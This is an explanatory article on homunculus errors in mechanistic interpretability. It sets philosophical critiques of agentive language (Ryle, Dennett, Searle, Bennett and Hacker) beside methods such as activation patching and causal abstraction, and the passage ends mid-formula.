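# Homunculus errors in mechanistic interpretability

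## The error, and the parts of a language model it concerns

Mechanistic interpretability is the part of AI research that explains what a neural network does in terms of what its internal parts do. Most of the networks studied are now large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Researchers often describe the parts with agentive verbs, which normally describe what people do, such as "check", "decide", "notice" and "plan". *The Validation Gap* (Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues, 2025), a study of how small language models spot mistakes in simple sums, contains a typical example. It reports that spotting mistakes depends heavily on certain attention heads, units that carry information from one place in a text to another, and that these heads "check for surface-level alignment of numerical values".

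A reader can take the word "check" here in at least three ways. First, it may be shorthand for a computation that the researchers already know. An attention head computes a weight for pairs of positions in the text, and here the weight is high, on average, where two digits match. Used this way, the word implies nothing mysterious, since a few multiplications can compare two digits.

The word "check" may also be a placeholder, which does no harm as long as the author says it is one. Experiments can show that a model's verdict depends on certain heads before anyone knows what those heads compute, and "check" then stands in for the missing explanation. Biologists used "gene" this way for decades before they knew what genes are made of.

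The head can also be described as a small agent that looks at both numbers, knows they should agree, and notices when they don't. This description explains the model's ability to detect errors by giving the same ability to the head.

A homunculus error, from the Latin for "little man", is explaining a system's ability by giving one of its parts the same ability, or one as hard to explain, and leaving that part's ability unexplained. Philosophers have argued since Gilbert Ryle's work in the 1940s about when inner agents make an explanation circular. The usual term for avoiding this circularity comes from Daniel Dennett, who said that an account *discharges* an inner agent when it replaces the agent with simpler operations that can be described without agentive verbs.

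It is fine for an explanation by parts to leave the parts themselves to be explained later. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) follows philosophers of science in describing a mechanism as a set of entities and activities organised to produce some phenomenon. It adds that mechanisms nest. One scientist treats the firing of a neuron as a simple activity, while another asks how firing works and finds ion channels that open and close. Saying that an attention head "checks" something can be harmless in the same way, if "check" names an activity that can be explained at a lower level. It becomes a problem when explaining how the head checks is no easier than answering the original question. The wording alone does not show which is the case, because an author may mean "check" as shorthand while a reader takes the same sentence to describe an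 agent.

Anthropomorphism is a broader and looser concept than the homunculus error. Ibrahim and Cheng (2025), in *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, define it as the attribution of human traits to technology. Someone who calls a chatbot "confused" after a bad answer is anthropomorphizing it, perhaps wrongly, but isn't committing a homunculus error, because they aren't explaining the model by its parts. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) describes the mistake of treating the whole model as a unified subject with stable beliefs, goals and feelings. It also describes the opposite mistake of treating next-word prediction as proof that a model has no access to meaning. A person can avoid both mistakes and still commit a homunculus error.

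The error can occur without attributing a human trait to part of the model. Suppose someone explains how a model tells French from English by pointing to a "language-identification module". Hardly anyone would call that anthropomorphic, but if the module is described only as identifying languages, how it does so is still unexplained.

For the same reason, disclaimers protect against the error less than they seem to. *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (2026) quotes researchers who apply words such as "thought", "metacognition" and "deception" to a model's behaviour and internal activations, but deny that these words imply human-like mechanisms or consciousness. The denial addresses anthropomorphism but doesn't explain what the activations do.

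### A loop named UNDERSTAND

The worry is much older than language models. In 1976 the computer scientist Drew McDermott criticized AI programmers for giving routines and data structures in their hand-written programs names like "UNDERSTAND" or "GOAL", which he called wishful mnemonics. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) quotes the central passage. McDermott argued that a researcher who calls the main loop of a program "UNDERSTAND" is, "until proven innocent", begging the question, and will probably mislead people, himself first of all. He advised calling the loop "G0034" and then trying to convince anyone that G0034 implements some part of understanding.

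The computer runs the same instructions under either name, so the name is no evidence about what the instructions do. Paine (2009), in a column that borrows the title of McDermott's paper, *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*, describes a gap between what the programmer would like the program to do and what it does. *Truly Part of You*, on Read the Sequences, retells another of McDermott's examples, a program that stores the link "HAPPINESS is a STATE-OF-MIND". Renaming the second item G1073 leaves the program with "HAPPINESS is a G1073", which looks much less like knowledge of happiness. A loop called UNDERSTAND may still implement understanding, as McDermott allowed, but the evidence has to come from the code.

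Even if experts know that such words are only shorthand, Mitchell argues, the words can mislead the public and the press, and can shape how experts think about their systems without the experts noticing.

Training, rather than a programmer, produces the parts of a network by adjusting an enormous number of numerical settings. The parts start with labels as blank as G0034, such as "head 2 in layer 12". A researcher names a part after studying it, so the name may record a finding, whereas McDermott's programmers named parts for what they hoped the parts would do. Because each part already has a blank label, the renaming test is easy to run. Bertolazzi and colleagues call head 2 in layer 12 of one of their models a "consistency head". Without that name, there is still a pattern of attention weights and a change in the model's answers when the researchers interfere with a handful of such heads.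 People can then use this evidence to argue about whether the heads' behavior amounts to checking.

### From tokens to circuits

A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single characters. One of the models that Bertolazzi and colleagues studied splits the number 13 into two tokens, "1" and "3", so comparing 13 with 16 consists of two single-digit comparisons. Given the tokens so far, the model computes how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next. A program picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

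Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design that passes the text through a stack of layers. For each token the model starts from a vector, a long list of numbers, which it takes from a table. Each layer then adds to that vector. Leaving aside a rescaling step, the rule is:

vector after the layer = vector before it + output of the attention heads + output of the MLP

(The MLP, described below, is the other half of a layer.) The running vector at each token position is called the residual stream. Layers only add to it, so the final vector equals the starting vector plus every component's contribution, and researchers can study what each contribution did. A last matrix turns the final vector into one score, or *logit*, for each vocabulary token, and a softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. Experimenters often measure an effect as a change in the logit difference,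 which is the right answer's logit minus a competing answer's.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes components as "reading from and writing to" this stream. These verbs also suggest an agent, but they are harmless because reading here means multiplying the vector by a matrix and writing means adding to it.

Attention heads are the only parts that carry information between positions. Each head multiplies the vector at every position by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. To compute its output at one position, the head pairs the query there with the key at that position and at each earlier one. For each pair, it multiplies the two vectors entry by entry, sums the products, and divides by the square root of the number of entries to get a score. The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that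 sum to one. If there are only two positions, with scores of 2 and 0, their weights are about 0.88 and 0.12. The head multiplies each value by its weight, sums the results, multiplies that sum by a fourth matrix, and adds the product to the residual stream. This arithmetic is all that a head does, although the names "query" and "attention" suggest that one position asks and others answer.

The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) processes each position separately. One matrix maps the vector to a longer list of numbers, a simple function acts on each entry (in the original design it sets negative numbers to zero), and a second matrix maps the list back to the original length. The entries of the longer list are the neurons. Barez and colleagues say, roughly, that heads route and combine information across positions, while MLPs transform it and often supply stored facts.

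These numbers would be easiest to interpret if each neuron responded to a single concept. In an example from the same survey, a neuron would be strongly active at the word "blue", nearly inactive elsewhere, and able to shift the output towards blue things when someone raised its activation. Many neurons, however, respond to several concepts that seem unrelated. Researchers have therefore turned from single neurons to features, which are usually directions in the space of activations, each a fixed combination of many entries. One leading hypothesis is that models represent far more features than a vector has entries by letting the directions overlap slightly.

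To find the directions, researchers train a sparse autoencoder, a small auxiliary network that learns to rebuild each activation as a sum of a few items from a long list called a dictionary. The items have no labels, so a person or another language model writes one for each after looking at the texts that activate it most. Each label is a hypothesis about a real direction in the network. Williams and colleagues warn that "feature" can mean either the direction inside the network or the thing outside it that the direction represents, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) cautions that the features in prominent demonstrations may not be typical, and that a claim about human concepts needs evidence of the role a feature plays in the computation.

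A circuit is a set of components or features, with the connections between them, that together produce some behaviour. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) gives a standard small example. Given the text "Mr Dursley was thin and bold. Mr D", with the surname split into "D", "urs" and "ley", the model should predict "urs" next. Two attention heads produce this prediction. At the first "urs", a previous-token head adds information that the token before was "D". At the final "D", an induction head has a query that matches this information, so it gives the position of "urs" a high weight and raises the score of "urs" as the next token. This account explains the prediction without saying that the model "remembers the name".

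Some researchers, as here, look for the components behind a general ability and test them on a set of prompts. Others trace how features lead to one answer on one prompt. The circuit they find may explain little about how the model answers other prompts.

### Three ways to interfere

An attention head's activity may correlate with an ability without contributing to it. To test whether the head contributes, researchers change a value inside the model and observe the effect on the output.

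Activation patching takes three runs. The first uses a clean prompt, such as the "Mr D" text. The second uses a corrupted prompt, such as the same text with the first "D" changed to "K", so that nothing earlier matches the final "D" and the score of "urs" should fall. The third uses the corrupted prompt again but overwrites one activation, such as the output of the previous-token head at "urs", with its value from the clean run. If the score of "urs" recovers, that output was enough, in this setting, to bring the behaviour back. A positive result shows which activation carried the needed information, but not how the head produced it. The result may also not hold in a changed network. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026) point out in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* that patching one head at a time generally can't reveal whether the head's effect would stay the same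 if a head upstream changed.

Ablation removes a component's contribution, for example by setting the induction head's output to zero, or to its average over many texts, while the model runs on the clean prompt. If the model no longer favours "urs", the behaviour needed that head on that prompt. If nothing changes, that is often not enough to show that the head is idle. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves, for a simplified model, that patching and ablation can disagree, and traces the disagreement to redundancy. If three heads all copy "urs" and any one of them is enough, patching one restores the behaviour, but ablating one changes nothing because the other two still copy "urs".

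Steering adds a vector to the residual stream to make a concept more active. For example, a researcher might add a multiple of a direction that seems to represent blue at every position, then ask the model to describe a ripe tomato. If the model describes the tomato as blue, and random vectors of the same length have no such effect, then the direction has a causal influence on whether the model talks about blue. But the model might make little use of that direction without steering, and it might also represent blue elsewhere. Barez and colleagues make this last point about refusal. A single direction can steer a model towards or away from refusing requests without being the model's only or complete representation of refusal.

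Because each method has gaps, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls for several kinds of evidence before a circuit is accepted. Patching should restore the behaviour and ablation should destroy it, the effect should hold on prompts that weren't used in the search, and a simpler replacement for the circuit should preserve the behaviour. The replacement test bears most directly on agentive verbs, and causal abstraction formally tests a closely related idea. Patching and ablation can both succeed on a head that nobody understands, in which case "check" is still a placeholder. But if a researcher can replace the head with a few lines of arithmetic and the model still catches the same errors, the arithmetic explains the checking without a homunculus.

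## When explaining a mind by smaller agents is a fallacy

Explaining sight by a viewer inside the brain leaves that viewer's own sight unexplained. When someone looks at a tree, the lens of the eye casts a small upside-down image of it on the retina. In what Dennett called the Cartesian theatre, nerves carry this image into the brain, where something looks at it. If this inner viewer sees as people do, with an image forming inside it and something looking at that image, it needs a viewer of its own, and so does that viewer. *Reductionism ad absurdum* (Nizami, 2017), a critique of later attempts to defend inner agents, recounts that Descartes warned against this idea in the seventeenth century.

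Inner controllers raise the same problem. A contributor to the Principia Cybernetica Web, an online encyclopedia of cybernetics, discusses the idea of the mind as a control centre that assesses the situation and issues directions. The idea was meant to explain how a person reasons, but the control centre reasons like a person too, so the idea "merely shifts the difficulty".

### Ryle's regress and Kenny's fallacy

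In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), Gilbert Ryle described a regress that needs no inner person at all. He was attacking the view that an act is intelligent because the agent first thought about how to do it. Take a driver who brakes well on ice. On this view:

1. The braking is intelligent only because an intelligent act of thinking about how to brake came first and steered it.
2. Thinking about how to brake is also something that a driver can do intelligently or stupidly.
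3. So the thinking is intelligent only because an earlier intelligent act of thinking steered it, and the same goes for that earlier act.

The driver could never start, because it would be, in Ryle's words, "a logical impossibility for anyone ever to break into the circle". Ryle therefore rejected the first step, arguing that people do many things intelligently without theorising beforehand, and that theorising is itself something people do well or badly.

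Ryle's regress consists of acts, so an explanation can be circular without mentioning any inner agent. For example, "The model answers carefully because it first carries out a careful evaluation" is circular unless someone explains what the evaluation consists of.

The philosopher Anthony Kenny named the fallacy in his essay "The Homunculus Fallacy" (1971). He started from Wittgenstein's remark that only a human being, or something that behaves like one, can be said to see, to be blind or to be conscious. Kenny defined the fallacy as "the reckless application of human-being predicates to insufficiently human-like objects", and considered the little man in the head only its most naive form. Keil writes in *Homunkulismus in den Kognitionswissenschaften*, a German essay on the fallacy in cognitive science, that a theorist may also rely on an inner agent without mentioning it.

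Kenny's definition is wider than the one used here. It covers "the brain sees the tree" even when the writer goes on to explain, step by step, how the brain processes the image. An explanation can therefore be faulted for repeating the ability it was supposed to explain, or for giving the verb the wrong subject, however good it is otherwise. The standard defence of inner agents answers only the first objection.

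### What makes a regress vicious

Some infinite regresses are harmless. If it is true that snow is white, then it is true that it is true that snow is white, and so on forever. Philosophers call a regress vicious when it contradicts something we know or defeats the purpose of the explanation. An endless series of inner viewers does both, because it wouldn't fit into a finite brain and every step uses sight to explain sight.

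In an old story, the Earth rests on a giant turtle, which rests on a larger turtle, and so on down. The first turtle is a sort of answer to why the Earth doesn't fall. But no number of turtles can explain why anything stays up at all, because each one must already be staying up before it can support what is above it.

A theorist could end the series of viewers by declaring that the third one simply sees, but sight would still be unexplained. However long the series is, the explanation fails because each viewer is given the same ability it was meant to explain. Saying that a model detects errors because one of its heads detects errors has the same defect, though it takes only one step. A repaired explanation would have to use a different ability at each step.

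### Agents that get less able

The psychologist Fred Attneave proposed this repair in "In Defense of Homunculi" (1961). In a passage that Nizami quotes, he argued that the series becomes endless only when a theorist leaves the whole job to the homunculus. If other processes do some of the work, the homunculus has less to do. Attneave thought there could even be a nest of homunculi, as long as each one had some functions that the next one inside it lacked.

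Jerry Fodor defended a similar view against Ryle in 1968, using a deliberately silly story about tying shoes. A little man in the head reads instructions from a book on shoe-tying. For each instruction, such as taking one end of the lace in the left hand, he pushes a matching button, and machinery moves the hand. Fodor argued that such a theory is respectable if the instructions eventually break down into elementary operations, which the nervous system carries out without consulting further instructions. This stops Ryle's regress, because no one performs an elementary operation intelligently or stupidly.

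The best-known version is in Dennett's *Brainstorms* (1978). A passage from it, quoted in Dennett's *Competition in the brain* (2008), describes an AI programmer who sets out to build a computer that understands questions in English. The programmer divides the job among "evaluators, rememberers, discriminators, overseers and the like", each of which is a homunculus. The programmer then breaks each one down into smaller and less clever homunculi, until those that remain need only enough intelligence to pick the larger of two numbers when told to, which a machine can do.

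In the same book, Dennett compared using words such as "signal" and "command" to taking out a loan of intelligence. A signal is useless without something to read it, so a theorist who describes signals in the brain also has to explain what reads them. Discharging that reader settles the loan. An author who calls a term a placeholder admits that the loan is still outstanding.

William Lycan, who developed this approach in the 1980s, stressed that a mind has many levels of organisation. On this view, an explanation doesn't have to go all the way down to physics to discharge "check". One level down may be enough, if the operations there are simpler and well understood.

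### From "decide" to a pair of switches

Suppose one part of a chess program "decides" which of four moves to play, and another part has already scored the moves 5, 3, 6 and 2. The decider can work like a knockout tournament, in which 5 beats 3, 6 beats 2, and then 6 beats 5. It only needs to tell which of two numbers is larger.

Telling which number is larger takes only comparisons of single digits. In binary, 5 is 101 and 6 is 110. Reading from the left, the first digits are both 1. The second digits are 0 and 1, so the number with the 1 there is larger, and that is 6. In general, for three-digit binary numbers a₁a₂a₃ and b₁b₂b₃, a is larger than b exactly when one of these holds:

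- a₁ = 1 and b₁ = 0
- a₁ = b₁, and a₂ = 1 and b₂ = 0
- a₁ = b₁ and a₂ = b₂, and a₃ = 1 and b₃ = 0

Two switches in a row can test whether a₁ = 1 and b₁ = 0. The first switch closes when a₁ is 1, and the second opens when b₁ is 1, so current flows through both only when both conditions hold. Switches in a row work as "and", and switches side by side work as "or", which is enough to build the other tests. The current can then open a path that passes the larger number on to the next round, which leaves nothing for a decider to do.

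Comparing the scores of possible moves explains how a chess program decides, but not how it evaluates the moves. If the part that scores them does so by understanding chess, the program still contains a clever homunculus. Similarly, when a program always takes the token a language model scores highest, it chooses by comparing scores, and nearly everything worth explaining is how the model produced them.

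Dennett later came to believe that neurons compete for energy, raw materials and influence, and that he had stopped the regress "at least one step too early". He still thought that a machine could replace each neuron. He contrasted neurons with computer parts, which don't have to compete because they get all the power they need, so his original adders and comparers probably fit artificial networks better than brains. His revision also shows that the lowest parts can be agents of a sort. A neuron that "wants" energy is no more mysterious than a yeast cell that does, and its wanting isn't the ability the theory set out to explain.

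Nizami thinks the whole strategy fails. He argues that nested controllers would all end up with the same responsibilities, and that neurons don't sit inside other neurons, so nothing in the brain could correspond to the nested controllers. The chess example seems to answer both points. The part that compares digits does less than the part that compares numbers, and the switches can lie side by side because the nesting is in the procedure. It is harder to dismiss his more general charge that Attneave and Dennett try to reduce intentionality, the way thoughts are about things, to processes that aren't about anything.

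### Whether the switches need a reader

John Searle argued in "Is the Brain a Digital Computer?" (1990) that the strategy only appears to get rid of the last homunculus. Electrical circuits contain voltages and currents, and an observer has to decide to treat these as ones and zeros. If so, the computation at the bottom level depends on an interpreter outside the system.

The chess circuit can illustrate his point. Suppose an engineer decides to read every 1 as 0 and every 0 as 1. The pattern 101 now stands for 2 and 110 for 1. The switches still pass on 110, but it now represents the smaller number. Searle went further and suggested that the wall behind him was running WordStar, a word processor of the time, since some pattern of molecular movements in the wall would match the program's structure.

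Several philosophers replied that such a match is too easy to find to show that a system is running a program. The system must also be one that *would* have gone through different states if its input had been different, and the wall doesn't meet this condition. Searle had anticipated stricter definitions of computation, and answered that treating physical states as symbols would still depend on an observer.

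Another reply is based on what the states do. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, reviews theories of what makes an internal state represent one thing rather than another. Most rely on information, meaning what the state correlates with, or on use, meaning what it causes. In the chess program, patterns such as 110 correlate with strong moves and cause the program to play them, which favours reading them as high scores regardless of which reading the engineer prefers. Chalmers adds that few people expect either principle to give a complete theory.

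We may not need to settle this to identify a homunculus error. The currents cause the program to play a certain move whether or not anyone reads them as numbers. Searle's argument casts doubt on the claim that the circuit literally compares numbers, but it doesn't show that the explanation of the program's choice relies on a hidden chooser.

### Whether a part can decide anything

In *Philosophical Foundations of Neuroscience* (2003), the neuroscientist Max Bennett and the philosopher Peter Hacker objected to making the brain the subject of verbs like "decide". They called the mistake the mereological fallacy, after mereology, the study of parts and wholes. It means ascribing to a part of an animal something that makes sense only for the whole animal. We say that people see and decide because of how they look around, reach for things and answer questions. A brain does none of this, so for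 Bennett and Hacker "the brain decides" is meaningless rather than false.

They also accused neuroscientists of replacing the soul with the brain while keeping the rest of Descartes's picture. In a later essay in *Myths of the Mind and Myths of the Brain*, Kenny draws a similar contrast between Aristotle's view that a human being is a rational animal and Descartes's view that a person is a spirit temporarily united with a body. Kenny sides with Aristotle.

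This objection is independent of any regress. A researcher who traces a part's "deciding" down to switches has avoided the homunculus error, but Bennett and Hacker would still object to the word. They allow scientists to give old words new technical senses, but they criticize drawing conclusions that follow only from the old sense. For example, neuroscientists can call the orderly correspondence between areas of the brain and areas of the visual field a "map", but it doesn't follow that the brain reads its maps. "Attention" in a transformer carries a similar risk, because someone might infer from a high weight that the head has noticed something.

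Dennett replied to them in an exchange published as a book in 2007. He agreed that it would be a mistake to ascribe full-blown belief or pain to part of a brain, but said that theorists ascribe only a weaker kind of belief to the parts, without many of the word's everyday implications. Researchers have to find out whether this helps by doing the science, because no rule about the ordinary use of words can settle it in advance.

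The disagreement then depends on what "believes" still means when it is applied to a part in a weakened sense. If a researcher can specify that meaning, for example as a signal that is high when a statement is true and that changes the model's answer, they have largely replaced the verb with a description of what the part does. If they can't, Dennett's reply does little to justify using the word.

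Carrie Figdor rejects the idea that such verbs need weakening. In *Pieces of Mind* (2018) she defends literalism, the view that scientists who say that neurons prefer or that fruit flies decide can be speaking as literally as when they say it of people. One of her main arguments concerns mathematical models. In the drift-diffusion model of decisions, evidence for one option over another builds up in small steps:

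evidence after a step = evidence before it + average drift + random noise

The decision comes when the total crosses one of two thresholds. Researchers have fitted this model to people making quick judgements and to fruit flies choosing between odours. Figdor takes such shared models as evidence that "decide" refers to the same kind of process in both, and sees no reason to treat the human case as the standard.

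A shared equation is not conclusive, however. Similar mathematics describes a pollen grain drifting in water, and nobody thinks the grain decides anything. More importantly, a literally true description can still fail to explain. "The choir sings because its members sing" is true, but it doesn't explain how anyone sings. If an attention head literally decides, someone still has to explain how. In Figdor's example, the model largely explains this, because adding up evidence until it reaches a threshold doesn't require a decider.

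### Functional analysis and filler terms

Dennett's rule that the parts must be less clever than the whole leaves open how much less. In "Functional Analysis" (1975), Robert Cummins treated this as a matter of degree. He argued that we explain a capacity by analysing it into other capacities that produce it when exercised in an organised way. On an assembly line, for example, each worker does one small job, and together they build a product none could build alone. Cummins held that such an analysis explains more when the smaller capacities are much less sophisticated than the whole and different in kind from it, and when their organisation accounts for more of the overall capacity.

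By this standard, we explain little by dividing "detects errors in sums" into "detects errors in the tens" and "detects errors in the units". The parts are narrower, but they still detect errors. The chess example explains more, because opening and closing a switch is nothing like deciding on a move.

An analysis can be simple enough and still be wrong about the system. Carl Craver, a philosopher of neuroscience, distinguishes models of how something could possibly work from models of how it actually works. The switches show how a chess program could pick a move, but another program might do it differently.

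Craver also distinguishes complete descriptions of a mechanism from sketches, which have gaps. Scientists often cover the gaps with filler terms such as "encode", "process" and "represent". He warns that forgetting these terms are placeholders leaves researchers with an illusion of understanding. The terms aren't especially human, but they can hide a gap as well as "decide" can.

In *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, Kästner and Crook recommend using the strategies of the life sciences to fill the gaps in accounts of neural networks. Researchers decompose an ability into sub-functions, often repeatedly, and localize each one in a part of the system. They also recompose the system from its parts. One of Kästner and Crook's examples is CLIP, a model trained to match images with text. When researchers stuck a paper label with the word "phone" on an apple, CLIP classified the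 apple as a phone.

When CLIP misclassifies a labelled apple, one could say that it "reads the label and believes it". A map of the image showing that the label influenced the result would support "reads the label", but it wouldn't explain why the label outweighed the apple. Researchers found neurons in CLIP that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name, so the word can activate some of the same neurons as the object. This makes the mistake much easier to understand without saying that CLIP believes the label, but it doesn't explain how those neurons recognise a written word.

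### Knowledge, features and circuits in AI

Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell called a 2023 paper "The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying". The title attributes knowledge to a state of the model, and Williams and colleagues ask whether readers should take that claim at face value. Azaria and Mitchell trained a classifier, a small separate network, to predict from a language model's activations whether a statement was true. Ben Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann later showed that such classifiers often failed on new kinds of statements, including negated ones. They also argued that a state counts as a belief only if the system uses it.

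Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark then tested whether a model uses a direction in its activations that is associated with truth. When they shifted the activations along that direction, the model treated false statements as true, or true ones as false. This is much better evidence of use than a successful classifier, because it shows that the model's answers depend on something along that direction. It doesn't show how the model works out which statements are true, so "knows" still stands in for an explanation of that step.

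Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, doubt that researchers can identify beliefs by checking a model's internals for a list of features. One of their reasons is that people can *accept* a claim, relying on it for practical purposes, without believing it. An internal state could pass the usual tests for belief but be closer to acceptance. We tell the two apart in people by changing the evidence or the practical stakes and watching what they do. Friedman and Duede want to study models in the same way, starting with the behaviour of the whole system in many settings. If they are right, the claim "this direction stores the model's belief" depends on facts about the model that studying the direction alone could not establish.

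Chalmers is more optimistic about examining a system's internals, but he too ascribes beliefs and goals to the system as a whole. He proposes "thought logging", which would examine an AI's computations and list its attitudes over time, such as the goal of winning a chess game and a probability of 0.8 that a certain move will win. This avoids the mereological fallacy because it ascribes the goal to the whole AI, even though the evidence can come from its parts. He also allows for generalized attitudes that don't require a mind. In this sense even a thermostat has the goal of reaching 70 degrees, and its workings are easy to describe without a homunculus.

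Chalmers warns that a feature's label may not name a concept the model has. Researchers found a feature in one of Anthropic's Claude models that is active when the model is being sycophantic, and they labelled it "sycophancy". But someone can flatter people without having the concept of flattery. The label may describe a tendency of the whole model, and saying that the model applies a concept of sycophancy to itself would be a further claim.

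Researchers can also overcorrect. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (Queloz and Beckmann, 2026) describes a "localisation fallacy", in which researchers find a reliable circuit that performs a task in some cases and conclude that the model doesn't understand what it is doing when that circuit is idle. This doesn't follow, because another circuit may be doing the same job equally well. The localisation fallacy differs from the mereological fallacy, which concerns what it makes sense to say of a part.

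Queloz and Beckmann also warn against concluding that a model lacks understanding because its answer depends partly on a crude heuristic. When one Claude model adds 36 and 59, one pathway estimates the sum at about 92 and another computes its last digit, 5. Together they give 95. Neither pathway can add two-digit numbers, as should be the case in a successful discharge. It would be odd to conclude from the simplicity of the parts that the whole can't add.

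Queloz and Beckmann defend the use of the word "understand" with what they call the reintroduction argument. Suppose a doctor wants to know whether to trust a model's diagnosis, and someone tells her that the model only matches patterns. She still needs to know whether it matches superficial patterns in medical language or patterns that track the causes of disease. They argue that drawing this distinction brings back the concept of understanding under another name.

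The argument is fairly convincing for whole models, where people have to decide what to trust, but it gives much less support to using agentive verbs for their parts. Queloz and Beckmann define understanding in terms of features, connections and circuits that reliably control the output, and none of these has to understand anything. They compare a transformer to a jury whose members leave notes for one another, and jurors have full human intelligence. But they also say which component each element of the comparison stands for, so the explanation still works without the jurors.

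### Four questions for an agentive verb

None of these philosophers offers a test for interpretability papers, but their arguments suggest four questions to ask when a researcher applies an agentive verb to a component:

1. What function does the verb name?
2. Is that function simpler than the ability it is supposed to explain?
3. Is there an account of the function that doesn't use the verb?
4. What is lost if a neutral label replaces the verb?

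Suppose someone says that an induction head "looks for" an earlier occurrence of the current token. The head gives a high weight to the token that came after that occurrence. This task is simpler than continuing a text correctly, and it can be described as a multiplication of queries and keys, without the verb "looks for". If the head were called "head A" instead, the explanation would be harder to remember but just as good.

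"The internal state knows when the model is lying" is a weaker explanation. "Knows" could mean that the state carries information about whether a statement is true, or that it makes that information affect the answer, and a classifier is evidence only for the first. Knowing that one is lying is also hardly simpler than what we wanted to explain. Without the word "knows", the account doesn't explain how the model separates true statements from false ones. Interchange interventions, which swap activations between runs, could test a proposed explanation of how it does this.

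The fourth question is McDermott's renaming test, and its answer depends on the other three. If renaming loses only brevity, the verb was shorthand. If it loses a useful distinction, as Queloz and Beckmann expect with "understand", the researcher can state that distinction directly. Replacing "the internal state knows" with "state A" leaves a real finding, which is that a classifier can often predict from state A whether a statement is true. But the finding no longer sounds like an explanation of how a model could tell that it was lying.

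## What causal abstraction tests, and what it leaves to the choice of words

Someone who writes "state A" instead of "the internal state knows" still has to work out what state A does. Causal abstraction is one way to test their answer. Researchers write down a simple algorithm that would produce the behaviour, propose which part of the network corresponds to each step, and then make matching changes to both. If the algorithm describes what happens inside the network, the changes should have matching effects.

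### Matching an algorithm to a network

Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, state the theory in terms of causal models. A causal model is a set of variables, each with a rule that sets its value from the values of other variables. A neural network and a short program are both causal models, but the network has an enormous number of variables (its activations) and the program has only a few. Intervening on a variable means setting its value by hand and letting everything that depends on it change accordingly.

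To compare an algorithm with a network, a researcher needs an alignment. For each variable in the algorithm, the alignment picks out a separate group of activations and supplies a map that translates those activations into a value of the variable. Some activations can stay unassigned. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if this holds for every intervention on the network that has a counterpart in the algorithm:

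translation of the network's state after the intervention = state of the algorithm after the matching intervention

Any claim about a particular component depends on the alignment. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that exact agreement between two models doesn't by itself show where the network represents each variable.

In practice, researchers mostly use activation patching, which Geiger and colleagues call an interchange intervention. They run the network on a base input and replace some of its activations with those from a run on a source input. Causal abstraction adds the algorithm, which predicts the output each patch should give. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the proportion of interchange interventions after which the network and the algorithm give the same output. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) notes that with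 large models, researchers usually aim for an approximate match between the network and the algorithm.

### A network that adds three numbers

Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* introduces the method with a network that adds three numbers. Suppose that such a network never makes a mistake. The hypothesis is that it first computes a subtotal S = a + b and then adds c, and that a certain part of the network, P, holds S. The test goes like this:

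1. On the base input (1, 2, 3), the subtotal is 3 and the output is 6.
2. On the source input (4, 5, 6), the subtotal is 9 and the output is 15.
3. In the algorithm, setting S to 9 while c stays at 3 gives 9 + 3 = 12.
4. The researcher runs the network on (1, 2, 3) again, but overwrites P with its activation from the (4, 5, 6) run. If the hypothesis is right, the network outputs 12.

Any other output counts against the hypothesis. If the network still outputs 6, P probably has no effect on the sum. An output of 9 would suggest that P holds only a, because 4 + 2 + 3 = 9, and an output of 15 would suggest that P holds the whole sum.

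An output of 12 is only weak evidence that P holds a + b, because the output would be the same if P held b + c or a + c. With b + c, for example, the patched network would add the base value of a to the source value of b + c, which gives 1 + 11 = 12. All three subtotals give the same output because each source number is 3 more than the corresponding base number. If the source were (4, 5, 20), a + b would still give 12, but the other two would give 26. One successful patch therefore proves little, so researchers report the IIA over many pairs of inputs.

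A network can also add perfectly without any such subtotal. One such network has two hidden units, where the first holds a + b/2, the second holds b/2 + c, and the output is their sum. Patching the first unit in our example gives 6.5 + 4 = 10.5, which doesn't match the hypothesis's prediction. Stanford AI Lab also mentions trained models with perfect task accuracy but imperfect IIA.

Another network might spread the subtotal over several units. Suppose one unit holds S + c, another holds S − c, and the output is the value of the first. On the base input these units are at 6 and 0, and on the source input they are at 15 and 3. Patching the first gives 15 and patching the second gives 6, so neither unit alone holds S. But half of their sum is S, and half of their difference is c. A researcher can convert the two activations into S and c, replace S = 3 with S = 9, and convert back. The units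 are then at 12 and 6, and the network outputs 12.

Apart from a change of scale, this conversion rotates the axes of the activation space by 45 degrees. Distributed alignment search finds a suitable rotation through training. Researchers need a method like this because trained networks usually spread information over many units.

### Telling whether two pairs match

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) discusses a test that psychologists have given to infants, chimpanzees and other animals. The subject sees two pairs of objects and has to judge whether the pairs are alike, meaning that the objects match in both pairs or in neither. Neural networks have learned to do this with new objects, which some researchers had thought they couldn't.

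It would be easy to explain this ability with inner judges: one part of the network judges the first pair, another judges the second, and a third compares their verdicts. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues wrote the weights of a small network by hand to show what could stand behind such a description. If we code the four objects a, b, c and d as 0s and 1s, the network in effect computes:

| |a − b| − |c − d| | − 0.99 |a − b| − 0.99 |c − d|

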